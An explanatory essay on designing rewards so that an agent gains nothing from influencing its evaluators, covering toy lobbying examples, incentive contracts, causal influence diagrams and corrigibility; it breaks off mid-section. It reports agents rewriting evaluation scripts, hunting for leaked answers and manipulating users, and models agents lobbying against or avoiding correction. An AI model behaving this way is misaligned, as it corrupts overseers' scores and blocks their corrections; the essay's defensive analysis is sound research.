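# How to reward an agent by evaluators' scores without rewarding it for influencing the evaluators

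## The problem: rewarding an agent by scores it can influence

In reinforcement learning, a designer trains an agent, a system that chooses actions, to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that depends on what happens. Some tasks have an obvious rule for setting it. A chess program, for example, can get 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Most useful work, such as writing a legal brief, has no such rule, so the designer relies on evaluators. An evaluator is a person, a program or another model that judges what the agent does and expresses the judgement as a number, the score.

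Score and reward are separate quantities, and the designer chooses how to compute the reward from the score. The simplest choice is to make the reward equal to the score the evaluator reports. The scoring process is everything that turns the agent's conduct into a reward: the evaluators, their standards, the information they have, and the channel that reports the score.

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use several kinds of evaluators. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ones: a reward model fitted to human raters' preferences, a language model acting as a judge, and an automatic checker such as a set of software tests. In each case, the reward stands in for something the developers cannot measure directly. The survey defines the gap between the two as Δ = r* − r̃, where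 r* is the true objective and r̃ is the reward used in training.

An agent can influence its evaluators because they are part of the world it acts in. A reviewer reads what the agent writes, and a test program may sit on a disk that the agent can edit. The designer wants reward to follow the scores, because they carry the designer's information about quality, but wants the agent to get no reward for influencing the evaluators.

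The second wish is only that the agent not be rewarded for influencing its evaluators. The agent may still change them, as any agent whose work people read will, and the designer doesn't have to define a good kind of influence and reward it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) draws the same line for what it calls delicate state, a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. The goal is an agent with no incentive to control delicate state. The agent can still affect that state as a side effect, so the approach is safe only where the state is robust to such effects. A post on the forum LessWrong, *maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, follows an idea of Chris Olah's and combines both wishes in one goal, which is to maximise the reward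 while ignoring any effect that runs through the program that determines it.

### A reviewer open to lobbying

Suppose an agent does jobs for one human reviewer, and a job's true score is the score the reviewer gives when judging the work on its merits. The agent can work carefully, for a true score of 8. Or it can rush, for a true score of 5, and also lobby the reviewer, who then adds 6 to every score, so the rushed job receives an 11.

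| What the agent does | True score | Score the reviewer reports | Reward if the designer pays the raw score | Reward if the designer pays the uninfluenced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Rushed work and lobbying | 5 | 11 | 11 | 5 |

Lobbying earns 3 points more than care under the raw score but 3 points less under the uninfluenced score, which still reflects the reviewer's opinion of the work. But the designer sees only the 11, and can't tell from it whether the work was superb or whether it was mediocre and lobbying added 6 points. The 5 is the score the reviewer would have given if the agent hadn't lobbied, so the designer never observes it.

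The example assumes that the reviewer judges well when the agent does not influence them. This is a large assumption, but it isolates the problem of influence from the other faults a scoring process can have.

An agent's policy gives the probability that it takes each action in each situation. A policy's expected reward is the average reward over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An agent that works carefully with probability q, and rushes and lobbies otherwise, has an expected raw reward of 8q + 11(1 − q), or 11 − 3q. This increases as q decreases, so training on raw scores pushes the agent to work carefully less often. Even unreliable lobbying can earn more than careful work. If the reviewer gives in only with probability p, rushing and lobbying has an expected reward of 5 + 6p, which is more than 8 when p is above one half.

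Most tasks run over many steps, and the standard model for them is the Markov decision process. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) describes it as a set of possible world states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s) that assigns a number to each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over an episode, or one complete run.

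Suppose the state records whether the reviewer is neutral or won over, and the effect of lobbying lasts. Two careful jobs earn 8 + 8 = 16 in raw scores. Lobbying on the first job and working carefully on the second earns 11 + 14 = 25, because the lobbying adds 6 to both scores. A designer who inspected only the second job would see careful work with a high score and no sign of a problem.

Textbook reinforcement learning leaves this possibility out because, as Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *REALab*, the usual models assume secure feedback: the reward the agent observes always equals the true one. Their own model passes the true feedback D through a corruption function c, which depends on the state of the world, and the agent's actions can change that state. In the lobbying example, c(D) = D while the reviewer is neutral and c(D) = D + 6 after the lobbying. The theory also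 puts the source of reward outside the agent's environment, but the computer that stores a generalist agent's reward values is inside it, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes.

Good behaviour throughout training does not rule out this problem either. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) analysed an idealised agent that learns its goal from what it observes, and found that it can never distinguish the reward signal from what the signal represents. Its past rewards fit the hypothesis that good work is rewarded and the hypothesis that high scores from the reviewer are rewarded equally well. The two hypotheses predict different rewards only when the agent can get high scores without doing good work, and by then the designer may have stopped watching. Because this result is about an ideal reasoner, it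 shows the direction in which real systems are pushed but not how often they go wrong.

### Tampering and gaming

Researchers use "reward hacking" for any way of getting reward without doing the task. Everitt and Hutter distinguish gaming, where the agent exploits a mistake in the process that computes its reward but leaves the process unchanged, from tampering, where the agent modifies the process.

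*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a clean case of gaming. An agent whose job was to identify defects raised its score from the same judge with a meaningless change of wording, while its actual precision did not change.

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, tested for tampering by having agents running on two small open language models improve machine-learning programs. The script that computed the final result was in a folder the agents could edit, but nobody told them to change it. In about half of the episodes, they tried to change the script or the way it reported its result. Where the setup allowed such edits, the reported number stopped measuring the trained program. When the experimenters computed the result from a clean outside copy, the observed rate of successful tampering fell to zero, and median running time rose by roughly 25 to 31 percent.

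Gaming and tampering need different fixes. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that a better model of the reward can in principle cure gaming, but says it is unknown whether this works in practice. Later evidence is mixed at best. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against judges that reason before scoring did well under a stronger reference judge, but they did so by producing adversarial outputs, which also did well on a public benchmark. A better judge does not help against tampering if the agent can alter or bypass it. Isolating the judge helps when it is a script, but Everitt and Hutter do not expect isolation or encryption to hold indefinitely as agents grow more capable, and prefer to remove the agent's motive to tamper. The case for removing the motive is even stronger with human evaluators,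 because a person's judgment can't be locked against changes the way a script can.

Lobbying the reviewer counts as tampering here because it changes the reviewer's standard for scoring. When the evaluators are people, though, the line between tampering and gaming is blurry. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on approval from simulated users. On political questions, it learned to agree with whatever the user already thought. This is gaming, because it exploits an existing preference. In another setting, users were undecided about doing something harmful, such as trying smoking. The simulation gave those who went ahead a good experience, which could raise their later ratings, and the chatbot learned to steer users towards the harmful choice. That changes the evaluator, so it counts as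 tampering, although the researchers call both behaviours "feedback gaming". They grant that the second setting is unrealistic, but another result is harder to dismiss. When only 2 percent of users were open to manipulation, the chatbot learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else, so a designer who sampled a few ordinary evaluators would probably have missed the manipulation.

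Current agents often exploit such openings. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, tested seven agents, and found reward hacking in 20.8 to 76.1 percent of runs, depending on the agent. Adding a rule about valid solutions to the prompt cut the rate for GPT-5.4 from 62.2 to 37.8 percent but changed the rates for the other six much less. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) sealed the environment so that the answers to coding problems could not leak. Nearly every model tested still searched for them, first in the project's history and then across the file system, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui explains that the models had learned the shortcut earlier, in training environments that did leak. If that is right, securing the evaluator after training is too late, and the rewards given during training need to be fixed.

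### The opposite danger: guarding the scorer

A designer worried about lobbying might tie the agent's reward to the current reviewer's current standards, so that the agent gains by keeping them unchanged. This creates a different danger, because reviewers make mistakes. When the designer discovers one and needs to correct or replace the reviewer, the agent stands to lose from the change.

Everitt and Hutter call a change to an agent's objective tampering if the agent makes it and correction if the user does. Other changes are accidents or the work of outsiders. An agent has an incentive to preserve its current reward function if it uses that function to evaluate its whole future and foresees that it will later act on whatever reward function it has then. This incentive is useful when it leads the agent to protect its objective from vandals, but unwelcome when the user is the one changing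 the objective. They call a system weakly corrigible if it has no incentive to prevent the user from updating its objective. A strongly corrigible system also has reason to keep the user's means of correction working and to avoid changes that would be hard to undo.

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) uses a toy world to show a slightly different way the guarding can arise. An agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps and gets its reward from whichever reward function is in force. The first function gives a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After the agent's sixth action, the people, now worried about the climate, replace it with a function that gives −2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. In one step the agent can build ten petrol cars, build ten electric cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining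 resources for lobbying, which delays the replacement by L steps.

Ten petrol cars earn 20 under the old function, and ten electric cars earn 10 under the new one. With L = 1, the agent gives up 2 points for a step of lobbying and delays the fall from 20 to 10 by one step, so it gains by lobbying. In Holtman's simulations, the best policy included lobbying at every level of lobbying power above zero, and once L was high enough the people never made the change. One remedy, Holtman's, is to compensate the agent exactly for the change. But a scheme that stops an agent from lobbying to change its evaluator, as the reviewer's agent did, does not automatically stop one from lobbying to keep its evaluators the same, as the factory's agent does.

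### Why a flat reward is no answer

Making the reward independent of everything the agent does would remove both dangers, but it would also remove the agent's reason to work. If every job received a flat reward of 7, the agent would gain nothing from lobbying, guarding the reviewer, or working carefully. Every policy would have the same expected reward, so training would have no basis for favoring one over another.

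Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) showed in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that there is little room for a reward that is informative but guaranteed harmless. They call a stand-in reward unhackable if a change of policy that raises its expected value never lowers the expected true reward. When the agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, two reward functions that rank policies differently can meet this condition only if one of them is constant.

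A third option in the lobbying example shows why. Suppose the agent can also do nothing, for a true score of 0, and a stand-in reward gives 8 for care, 1 for rushing and 0 for doing nothing. This reward ranks the three options correctly. But if the agent tosses a coin to choose between care and doing nothing, its expected reward is 4, compared with 1 for rushing, while its expected true score is 4, compared with 5 for rushing. Switching from rushing to the coin toss raises the expected reward and lowers the expected quality of the work.

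*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this result with a corrected companion theorem that is more encouraging. If the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, then under a mild condition there is always an unhackable stand-in that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Unhackability is also a stronger requirement than the designer's second wish, because it forbids every harmful trade between any two policies, while the second wish concerns only reward from influencing the evaluators. Even in the coin-toss example, careful work is still the best policy under the stand-in.

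The designer therefore needs a reward that the agent can affect by changing the quality of its work but not by changing the reviewer's disposition. The first step is to find where the incentive to influence the reviewer arises, usually with a causal influence diagram, a graph of what affects what. The second is to choose a scheme that removes that incentive but still allows legitimate correction. Because the scheme will rely on evaluators whose judgement the agent has not captured, the third step is to keep them independent of the agent and of one another. The last is to test the finished system, giving the agent a real chance to lobby the evaluators.

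## How to tell an incentive from a correlation

A designer can't tell what a score rewards just by checking whether past scores correlate with a careful measurement of quality, because the records cover only what the agent has already done. Suppose the agent in the lobbying example has sometimes worked carefully and sometimes rushed, but has never lobbied. Its true scores are 8 and 5, and its reported scores are also 8 and 5, so the correlation is perfect. Rushing and lobbying would still earn the highest reward, a reported score of 11, but the records don't include a job done that way.

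A correlation describes how two quantities moved together in observed cases, while an incentive depends on how the reward would change if the agent acted differently.

### Baker's two-action model

Economists have studied this problem in employee pay. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, describes how Sears paid its repair-shop mechanics based on the profits from repairs that customers authorised. The mechanics misled customers into authorising repairs they didn't need, and Sears dropped the scheme in 1992. The customers were in the same position as the lobbied reviewer, because the mechanics' pay depended on the customers' approval, which the mechanics could influence.

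Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that pay based on something other than the employer's real objective generally fails to produce the best effort, even from an agent who doesn't mind risk. How much it loses depends on the relationship between the measure and the objective. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) sums up a measure in two parameters, distortion and risk. Gibbons works through a small version of the model, in which the agent chooses two efforts, a₁ and a₂:

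V = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + noise

P = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + noise

V is the value to the designer and P is the performance measure. Each unit of effort a₁ adds f₁ to V and g₁ to P, and each unit of a₂ adds f₂ to V and g₂ to P. The noise terms average zero. The designer can't write a contract that ties pay to V, so the agent's pay is s + bP, where s is a fixed salary and b is the bonus rate. Effort costs the agent ½a₁² + ½a₂².

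A risk-neutral agent maximises its expected pay minus its cost:

s + b(g₁a₁ + g₂a₂) − ½a₁² − ½a₂²

A small increase in effort i earns the agent b·gᵢ per unit and costs it aᵢ per unit, so the agent stops at aᵢ = b·gᵢ. The f terms do not appear in this result, so what the designer values affects how the agent divides its effort only through the choice of measure and bonus.

The total surplus is the expected value minus the cost of effort, because pay only transfers money between the two sides. Substituting the agent's choices gives a surplus of b(f·g) − ½b²|g|², where f·g = f₁g₁ + f₂g₂ and |g|² = g₁² + g₂². Setting its derivative with respect to b to zero gives the best bonus rate, b* = (f·g)/|g|². The surplus at that rate is (f·g)²/(2|g|²). *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) uses this formula to compare measures.

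Now let a₁ be honest work and a₂ be tampering. Tampering adds nothing to the value, so f = (1, 0). One measure, g = (1, 1), responds equally to both efforts, and another, g = (1, 0), responds only to honest work.

| Measure | Bonus rate | Work | Tampering | Value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| g = (1, 1) | ½ (best) | ½ | ½ | ½ | ¼ | ¼ |
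| g = (1, 0) | 1 (best) | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |

When tampering can move the measure, the best bonus is half the full one and yields half the surplus. A full bonus yields no surplus. If tampering also did harm, with f = (1, −1), then f·g would be 0 and the best bonus would be zero, which is the flat reward again.

Lowering the bonus reduces both work and tampering but leaves their ratio unchanged, since a₂/a₁ = g₂/g₁ at every positive bonus rate. To get less tampering per unit of work, the designer has to change the measure. For a trained agent that bears no cost of effort, a smaller bonus doesn't even reduce the amount of tampering, because multiplying the agent's reward by a positive constant doesn't change how it ranks policies.

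In this model, if θ is the angle between the arrows f and g, the measure can produce at most cos²θ of the surplus that a perfect measure would allow. Here the angle is 45 degrees, so the share is one half. Budde warns that this share also depends on the cost function. When each effort makes the other easier, the same f and g can preserve three quarters of the surplus instead of half. Gibbons notes that the simple cost function also leaves out efforts that compete for the agent's attention. The angle is therefore a guide to the loss only when the efforts are independent and equally hard.

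### Adding shared noise

Suppose some jobs are much easier than others, and that easy jobs both turn out well and get high scores. A shared noise term N now enters both equations:

V = a₁ + N + e₁

P = a₁ + a₂ + N + e₂

The separate noise terms e₁ and e₂ each have a variance of 1. If the agent puts the same efforts into every job, the correlation between V and P is σ²/(σ² + 1), where σ² is the variance of N. If σ² is 99, the correlation is 0.99.

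The agent can't affect N, so its incentives have not changed and it still chooses aᵢ = b·gᵢ. The best bonus is still ½, the agent still spends half its effort on tampering, and the surplus is still ¼.

A measure that doesn't reward tampering can do badly on the same test. Suppose g = (1, 0) and the noise in P is unrelated to the noise in V. At constant effort the correlation is zero, but the best bonus is 1 and the surplus is ½. A designer who chose the measure with the higher correlation would choose the one that pays for tampering.

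Gibbons, crediting Baker, illustrates the difference between an incentive and a correlation with a division's earnings and the firm's share price. Business cycles push both up and down together, so they may correlate closely. Yet a manager paid on earnings has reason to neglect long-term investments, which the share price reflects and the earnings do not.

Noise matters if the agent dislikes risk. In *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2006), the best bonus for a single period is (f·g)/(|g|² + rσ²), where r is the agent's risk aversion and σ² is here the variance of the measure. More noise makes the best bonus smaller, but the agent still divides its effort in the ratio g₂/g₁.

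### What a correlation is good for

A correlation carries information if the agent stays close to the behaviour that produced it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a method on this. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and require the stand-in reward to have a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under that policy. They call it reward hacking if optimising the stand-in yields less true reward than the base policy does.

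In their traffic simulator, average speed correlates with short commutes as long as the controlled cars drive like people. When they trained the cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380. It also fell below the base policy's in the other four environments they tested, including insulin dosing and a language model trained against a learned reward.

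Their remedy is a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The agent maximises

J − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

where J is the average stand-in reward, σ is the standard deviation of the stand-in reward under the base policy, and χ² is a distance between the two policies that grows quickly when the agent often does things the base policy rarely did. With this kind of penalty the traffic reward reached −1,150, better than the base policy. That figure comes from the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a designer usually can't observe.

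In the lobbying example, such a penalty raises the average true score but doesn't stop the agent from lobbying. Suppose the base policy works carefully on 50 percent of jobs, rushes on 49 percent, and rushes and lobbies on 1 percent. Reported and true scores then have a correlation of 0.92. An agent that maximised reported scores alone would lobby on every job, and the average true score would fall from 6.5 to 5. With the penalty, λ is about 0.59, and the best policy works carefully on about 92 percent of jobs and lobbies on about 8 percent. The average true score rises to 7.8. But the agent lobbies nearly eight times as often as under the base policy, because it is still rewarded for lobbying.

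*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends the approach by training against a set of stand-ins that correlate well enough with the true reward, which protects against a wider range of mistakes in the reward. But correlation is still the condition for including a stand-in, and the reported score in the lobbying example would meet a threshold of 0.9.

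### Reading a causal influence diagram

In Baker's model, extra tampering raises P under the bad measure, g = (1, 1), but has no effect on P under the good one, g = (1, 0). Shared noise raises the correlation because N is a common cause of V and P, but the agent cannot affect P through N. A causal influence diagram lets the designer see this difference without knowing any of the numbers.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define the diagram as a set of nodes joined by one-way arrows that never form a loop. Some nodes are the agent's decisions, some are its rewards, and the rest are other facts about the world. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) draws decisions as rectangles, rewards as octagons, and everything else as circles or rounded boxes. An arrow from one node to another means that the first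 directly influences the second. An arrow into a decision, usually dotted, means that the agent knows the fact at the arrow's start when it chooses. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) still uses this notation to study how to get an AI system to report what it knows.

A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point forwards. When the designer pays the raw score, two such paths lead from the agent's action to its reward:

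- action → quality of the work → reported score → reward
- action → reviewer's mood → reported score → reward

The difficulty of the job has arrows into the quality of the work and the reported score. If the agent can see how hard the job is, the difficulty also has a dotted arrow into the action. No arrow runs from the action to the difficulty, so the agent can't change the difficulty, even if it can respond to it.

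By the graphical test, an agent can gain from influencing a variable X only if X lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward. When the reward is the raw score, the reviewer's mood lies on such a path, and so does the quality of the work, as the designer wants.

Now suppose the designer pays the score the reviewer would have given without being influenced. The diagram becomes:

- action → quality of the work → uninfluenced score → reward
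- action → reviewer's mood → reported score

The agent can still raise the reported score by putting the reviewer in a good mood. But the reported score doesn't affect the reward, so the reviewer's mood isn't on a causal path from the agent's actions to its reward. The quality of the work still affects the reward, so the agent still has an incentive to do good work.

### Why the test works

According to *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an incentive to control X requires that the agent can affect X and that X affects the reward. A chess program would gain if its opponent resigned at once, but it has no incentive to control whether this happens if none of its moves can affect it.

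The formal definition combines the two requirements in one thought experiment. The agent follows an optimal policy, but X alone is changed to the value it would have had if the agent had made some other decision, and this change affects whatever depends on X. If the expected reward changes, and would do so for every optimal policy, the agent has what Everitt and Carey's group call an instrumental control incentive on X.

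In the lobbying example, an agent rewarded by the raw score does best to rush and lobby, which gets a reward of 11. If we change only the reviewer's mood, to what it would have been had the agent worked carefully, the reward for the rushed job falls to 5, so the agent has an incentive to control the mood. An agent rewarded by the uninfluenced score does best to work carefully, which gets a reward of 8. If we give the reviewer the mood that lobbying would have produced, the reward is still 8, so this agent has no incentive to control the mood.

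The general case has a short proof. If no directed path runs from the decision through X to a reward, then either the decision can't affect X, so the thought experiment leaves X unchanged, or X can't affect the reward, so changing X makes no difference. In both cases the expected reward stays the same, whatever numbers the designer attaches to the diagram.

The designer can also break the link from the agent's action to the evaluator by isolating the evaluator, as Atinafu and Cohen did with their test script. Using the uninfluenced score as the reward instead breaks the link from the reviewer's mood to the reward.

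Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a system that recommends posts to a user and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions and the opinions affect the clicks, so the system may gain by making the user more predictable. They propose rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. The system would still benefit from choosing posts that suit those opinions, but not from changing them.

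The theorem covers a single decision, but choosing a whole policy counts as one decision. The theorem also extends to training methods. *MONA* (2025) used the same path criterion to compare ordinary reinforcement learning with a method that limits how far ahead the agent's reward reaches. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning can have an incentive to control every later state and reward, while one trained with the limited method has no such incentive beyond the immediate step.

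### Why a path does not prove an incentive

A missing path rules out an incentive in every case that fits the diagram, while a path shows only that an incentive is possible in some case that fits it. Carey and colleagues prove that possibility by constructing a case in which every node on the path copies the one before it and all other nodes are zero. The agent then gets 1 by choosing 1, and would lose it if X changed. The real system may have quite different numbers.

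The effect of lobbying in the running example was to add 6 points. Consider what happens if the reviewer is harder to move, while the diagram stays the same:

| Points that lobbying adds | Reward for careful work | Reward for rushing and lobbying | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 11 | The best policy lobbies |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | A better mood would pay, but not enough to make up for the rushed work |
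| 0 | 8 | 5 | The agent has no incentive to control the mood |

In the middle row, the agent has an instrumental control incentive under the formal definition because changing the reviewer's mood alone would raise a careful job's reward from 8 to 10. It doesn't lobby, because in this example it can lobby only by rushing the job. If it later found a way to lobby and still do a careful job, it would. So the designer can't tell from the diagram whether the agent has an incentive, and even proving that it has one isn't enough to predict what it will do.

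Two effects can also cancel each other out. If the designer subtracted exactly as many points as the good mood added, both paths would remain in the diagram, but the agent would gain nothing from the mood. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't compare the strength of different incentives. The designer needs numbers like Baker's f and g, or an experiment, to do that. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the diagram analysis descriptive for a related reason, and proposes to measure whether an incentive installed in a running agent changes what it does.

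Even if the diagram rules out an incentive, the agent may change the reviewer's mood as a side effect. The test also assumes that the agent values actions for what they cause, so it doesn't apply to an agent that treats correlation itself as a reason to act.

### When an arrow is missing from the diagram

A proof that an incentive is absent is only as reliable as the diagram it uses. Leaving out an arrow can make an unsafe scheme look safe. An unnecessary arrow causes at worst a false alarm, because adding arrows can create directed paths but never remove them. A designer who is unsure whether one thing influences another should therefore draw the arrow.

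Suppose the designer takes the reviewer's mood off the path by training a model to predict uninfluenced scores. The training data come from reported scores, and the agent had been lobbying for some of them. The designer has left out this chain:

earlier action → reviewer's mood → reported score → prediction model → reward

If half of the rushed jobs in the data came with lobbying, and the model can't distinguish them from the rest, it will predict 8 for a rushed job, the average of 5 and 11. This is the same as its prediction for careful work. If more than half came with lobbying, it will predict a higher score for rushed work than for careful work. Carey and colleagues see the same danger in the recommender, and suggest training its prediction model on users who have each seen only one post. They also warn that removing the incentive on one variable achieves little if a proxy for it remains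 on the path. For example, a reward for repeat business from the reviewer would encourage much the same lobbying as a reward for the reviewer's mood.

Test results can affect a teacher's pay even when the formal pay scheme ignores them. Kaarbøe and Olsen discuss an example of Baker's, in which a school system tests its pupils but doesn't base teachers' pay on the results, so that teachers have no reason to teach to the test. They object that good results may still convince the administration that a teacher is talented and lead to a higher salary later. A diagram that showed only this year's pay would leave out this path from results to salary.

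The agent may also find a route that nobody knew about. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues point to Super Mario, where players have made the game run arbitrary code by entering the right sequence of moves. In principle, an agent could use such a sequence to rewrite its own reward. A designer who drew a diagram of the game from its rules would leave out the arrow from the controller to the code that computes the reward.

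An older and broader test from the same 2019 paper identifies everything the agent would benefit from controlling, whether or not the diagram gives it a way to do so. In the lobbying example, that includes the reviewer's standards, the channel that reports the score, and the program that turns the score into a reward. An overlooked arrow from the action to any of these would create an incentive, so the designer should check most carefully that the agent has no access to them.

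## Fix the scoring standard before the agent acts

The agent gains from lobbying the reviewer because it values its future work by the standard the reviewer will hold at that time, and it can change that standard. The designer can remove this gain by having the agent value all its future work by the reviewer's current standard. Changing the reviewer's future standard then adds nothing to the value of the agent's current plan.

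Everitt and Hutter call this current-reward-function optimisation. They trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its reward function. In their notation, Θₜ is the scoring standard in force at time t, and R(Sₜ; Θₜ) is the reward that this standard assigns to the state of the world Sₜ. At time k, an ordinary agent chooses its action to maximise the expected value of

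Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

and an agent with a fixed standard maximises the expected value of

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

where both sums run over the remaining steps, from t = k + 1 to the end of the episode. Only the subscript of Θ differs. Θₖ already has its value when the agent acts at time k, so nothing the agent does from then on can change it.

In the two-job version of the lobbying example, lobbying on the first job and working carefully on the second earned 25 in raw scores, while two careful jobs earned 16. The reviewer is neutral before the first job. By that neutral standard, the lobbying plan is worth 5 + 8 = 13 and two careful jobs are still worth 16, so the agent works carefully.

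The agent must be able to apply the current standard to work it hasn't done yet. This is easy when the standard is a program, such as a reward model, because the agent can run a copy on any state it predicts. A human reviewer can't score that many predicted states, so the designer would have to fit a model to the reviewer's past scores and use that instead. Keeping the standard fixed also preserves its faults, including any that earlier lobbying introduced into those scores.

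### Three agents among rocks and diamonds

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the scheme in a gridworld, a small simulated board on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. At each step the reward is

Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each parameter is either +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds, but the starting standard gives +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. Two squares on the board represent the code of the reward function, and the agent flips a parameter by stepping on its square. A third square represents the user. If the agent crosses it, the user sets both parameters to their correct values. The user's square is next to the agent's starting point, but the agent can walk around it.

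The ordinary agent, which maximises whatever reward it will receive, sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything.

An agent with a fixed standard can behave in one of two ways, depending on how it predicts its own later actions. A foresighted agent expects to act later on whatever standard is then in force, but it values the future by today's standard, which favours rocks. It foresees that after meeting the user it would start collecting diamonds, which would be a loss by today's standard, so it walks around the user, leaves the parameter squares alone and gathers rocks. It plans by starting from the last step and moving backwards, predicting what its later self would do under each possible standard.

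An oblivious agent plans as if it will follow its current plan to the end. It doesn't need to predict future standards, and the user's square doesn't affect its plan. It crosses the square, and the user corrects the standard. At the next step, the agent replans under the corrected standard and gathers diamonds.

Suppose the board holds one diamond and two rocks, and the agent can bring any of them to the goal area. Once each agent has finished, its reward per step is:

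| Agent | Final standard (diamond, rock) | What it collects | Reward it receives | Reward by the user's intended standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +1, +1 | Everything | 3 | −1 |
| Foresighted | −1, +1 | Two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Oblivious | +1, −1 | One diamond | 1 | 1 |

The foresighted agent does worst by the user's standard. It never tampers with the reward parameters, but it avoids the one person who would correct them, so they stay wrong.

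The oblivious agent behaves oddly too. If the user corrected it halfway through the episode, it would spend the first half pushing rocks into the goal area and the second half pushing them out. It meets the user only because the user is on its route, and it would not make a detour to be corrected. An agent that tried to learn the intended standard from data it couldn't influence would go to the user at once.

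*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves similar results for agents that can rewrite their own goals at any time. In its example, an agent plays chess through a text interface with a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that gives the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If the agent discounts each later step by a factor of 0.9, a constant reward of 1 is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the most any policy can earn. An agent that values each future step by the goal in force at that step will therefore use the bug. A foresighted agent with a fixed standard won't, because its later self would have no reason to win at chess. An oblivious agent, which doesn't foresee this effect, is indifferent to the change and might make it by accident, just as a Mars rover might damage its own computer by driving into a rock.

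### What the standard must be like

Everitt and Hutter's argument depends on three assumptions about the scoring standard, each of which can fail in practice.

- **The standard is private.** It affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties can read the standard, the agent may gain by changing it, for example to convince them that it will cooperate.
- **The standard is uninformative about how the world works.** Suppose the user's reaction to a changed standard would reveal something useful, such as where more rocks are. A foresighted agent might then change the standard just to see the reaction. The oblivious agent doesn't need this assumption, because it plans as if its later selves will never see the later standards.
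- **The standard assigns rewards to states of the world only.** The reward for a future state must not depend on the standard in force when that state arrives. A standard that awarded points for whatever scores later evaluators reported would break this rule. The agent would be using today's standard throughout, but it could still gain by making tomorrow's evaluators more generous.

Many real systems will only partly meet these conditions. For example, a company that publishes its agent's scoring rules does not meet the privacy condition, so it needs to ask whether anyone would treat the agent differently if the rules changed.

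### Protection from accidents or openness to correction

The designer has to choose between the two agents. The foresighted agent protects its standard from accidental changes, but also from changes its owner wants to make. If the designer meant the standard to improve as the agent learned, a foresighted agent could gain by modifying itself to stop learning, according to the 2016 paper. The oblivious agent doesn't resist its owner's changes, but it doesn't protect the standard from anyone else either.

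Everitt and Hutter leave the designer to choose between the agents based on which danger matters more. When the evaluators are fallible and the designer expects to correct them, the oblivious agent looks like the better choice. The designer can protect that agent's standard with passwords and access controls, which can let the owner in and keep strangers out. The foresighted agent has an incentive to preserve its standard against changes by anyone, including the owner.

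A designer may also make this choice unknowingly by picking a learning algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analysed what common algorithms learn when a supervisor sometimes replaces the agent's chosen action with another. Some algorithms ignore the replacements, while others try to varying degrees to avoid the ones that lower their reward. Everitt and Hutter take this as a sign that Q-learning, which values an action as if the best available actions will follow it, may naturally produce oblivious agents. Some versions of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may produce foresighted ones.

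### Compensating the agent for a change of standard

An agent that plans ahead resists correction because it expects correction to leave it worse off, so the designer could leave its foresight intact and make up for that loss. Armstrong (2010) introduced this idea in *Utility indifference* with the example of a person who keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system if it turns against people. If the system valued its own destruction exactly as much as success, it would gain nothing by seizing the detonator.

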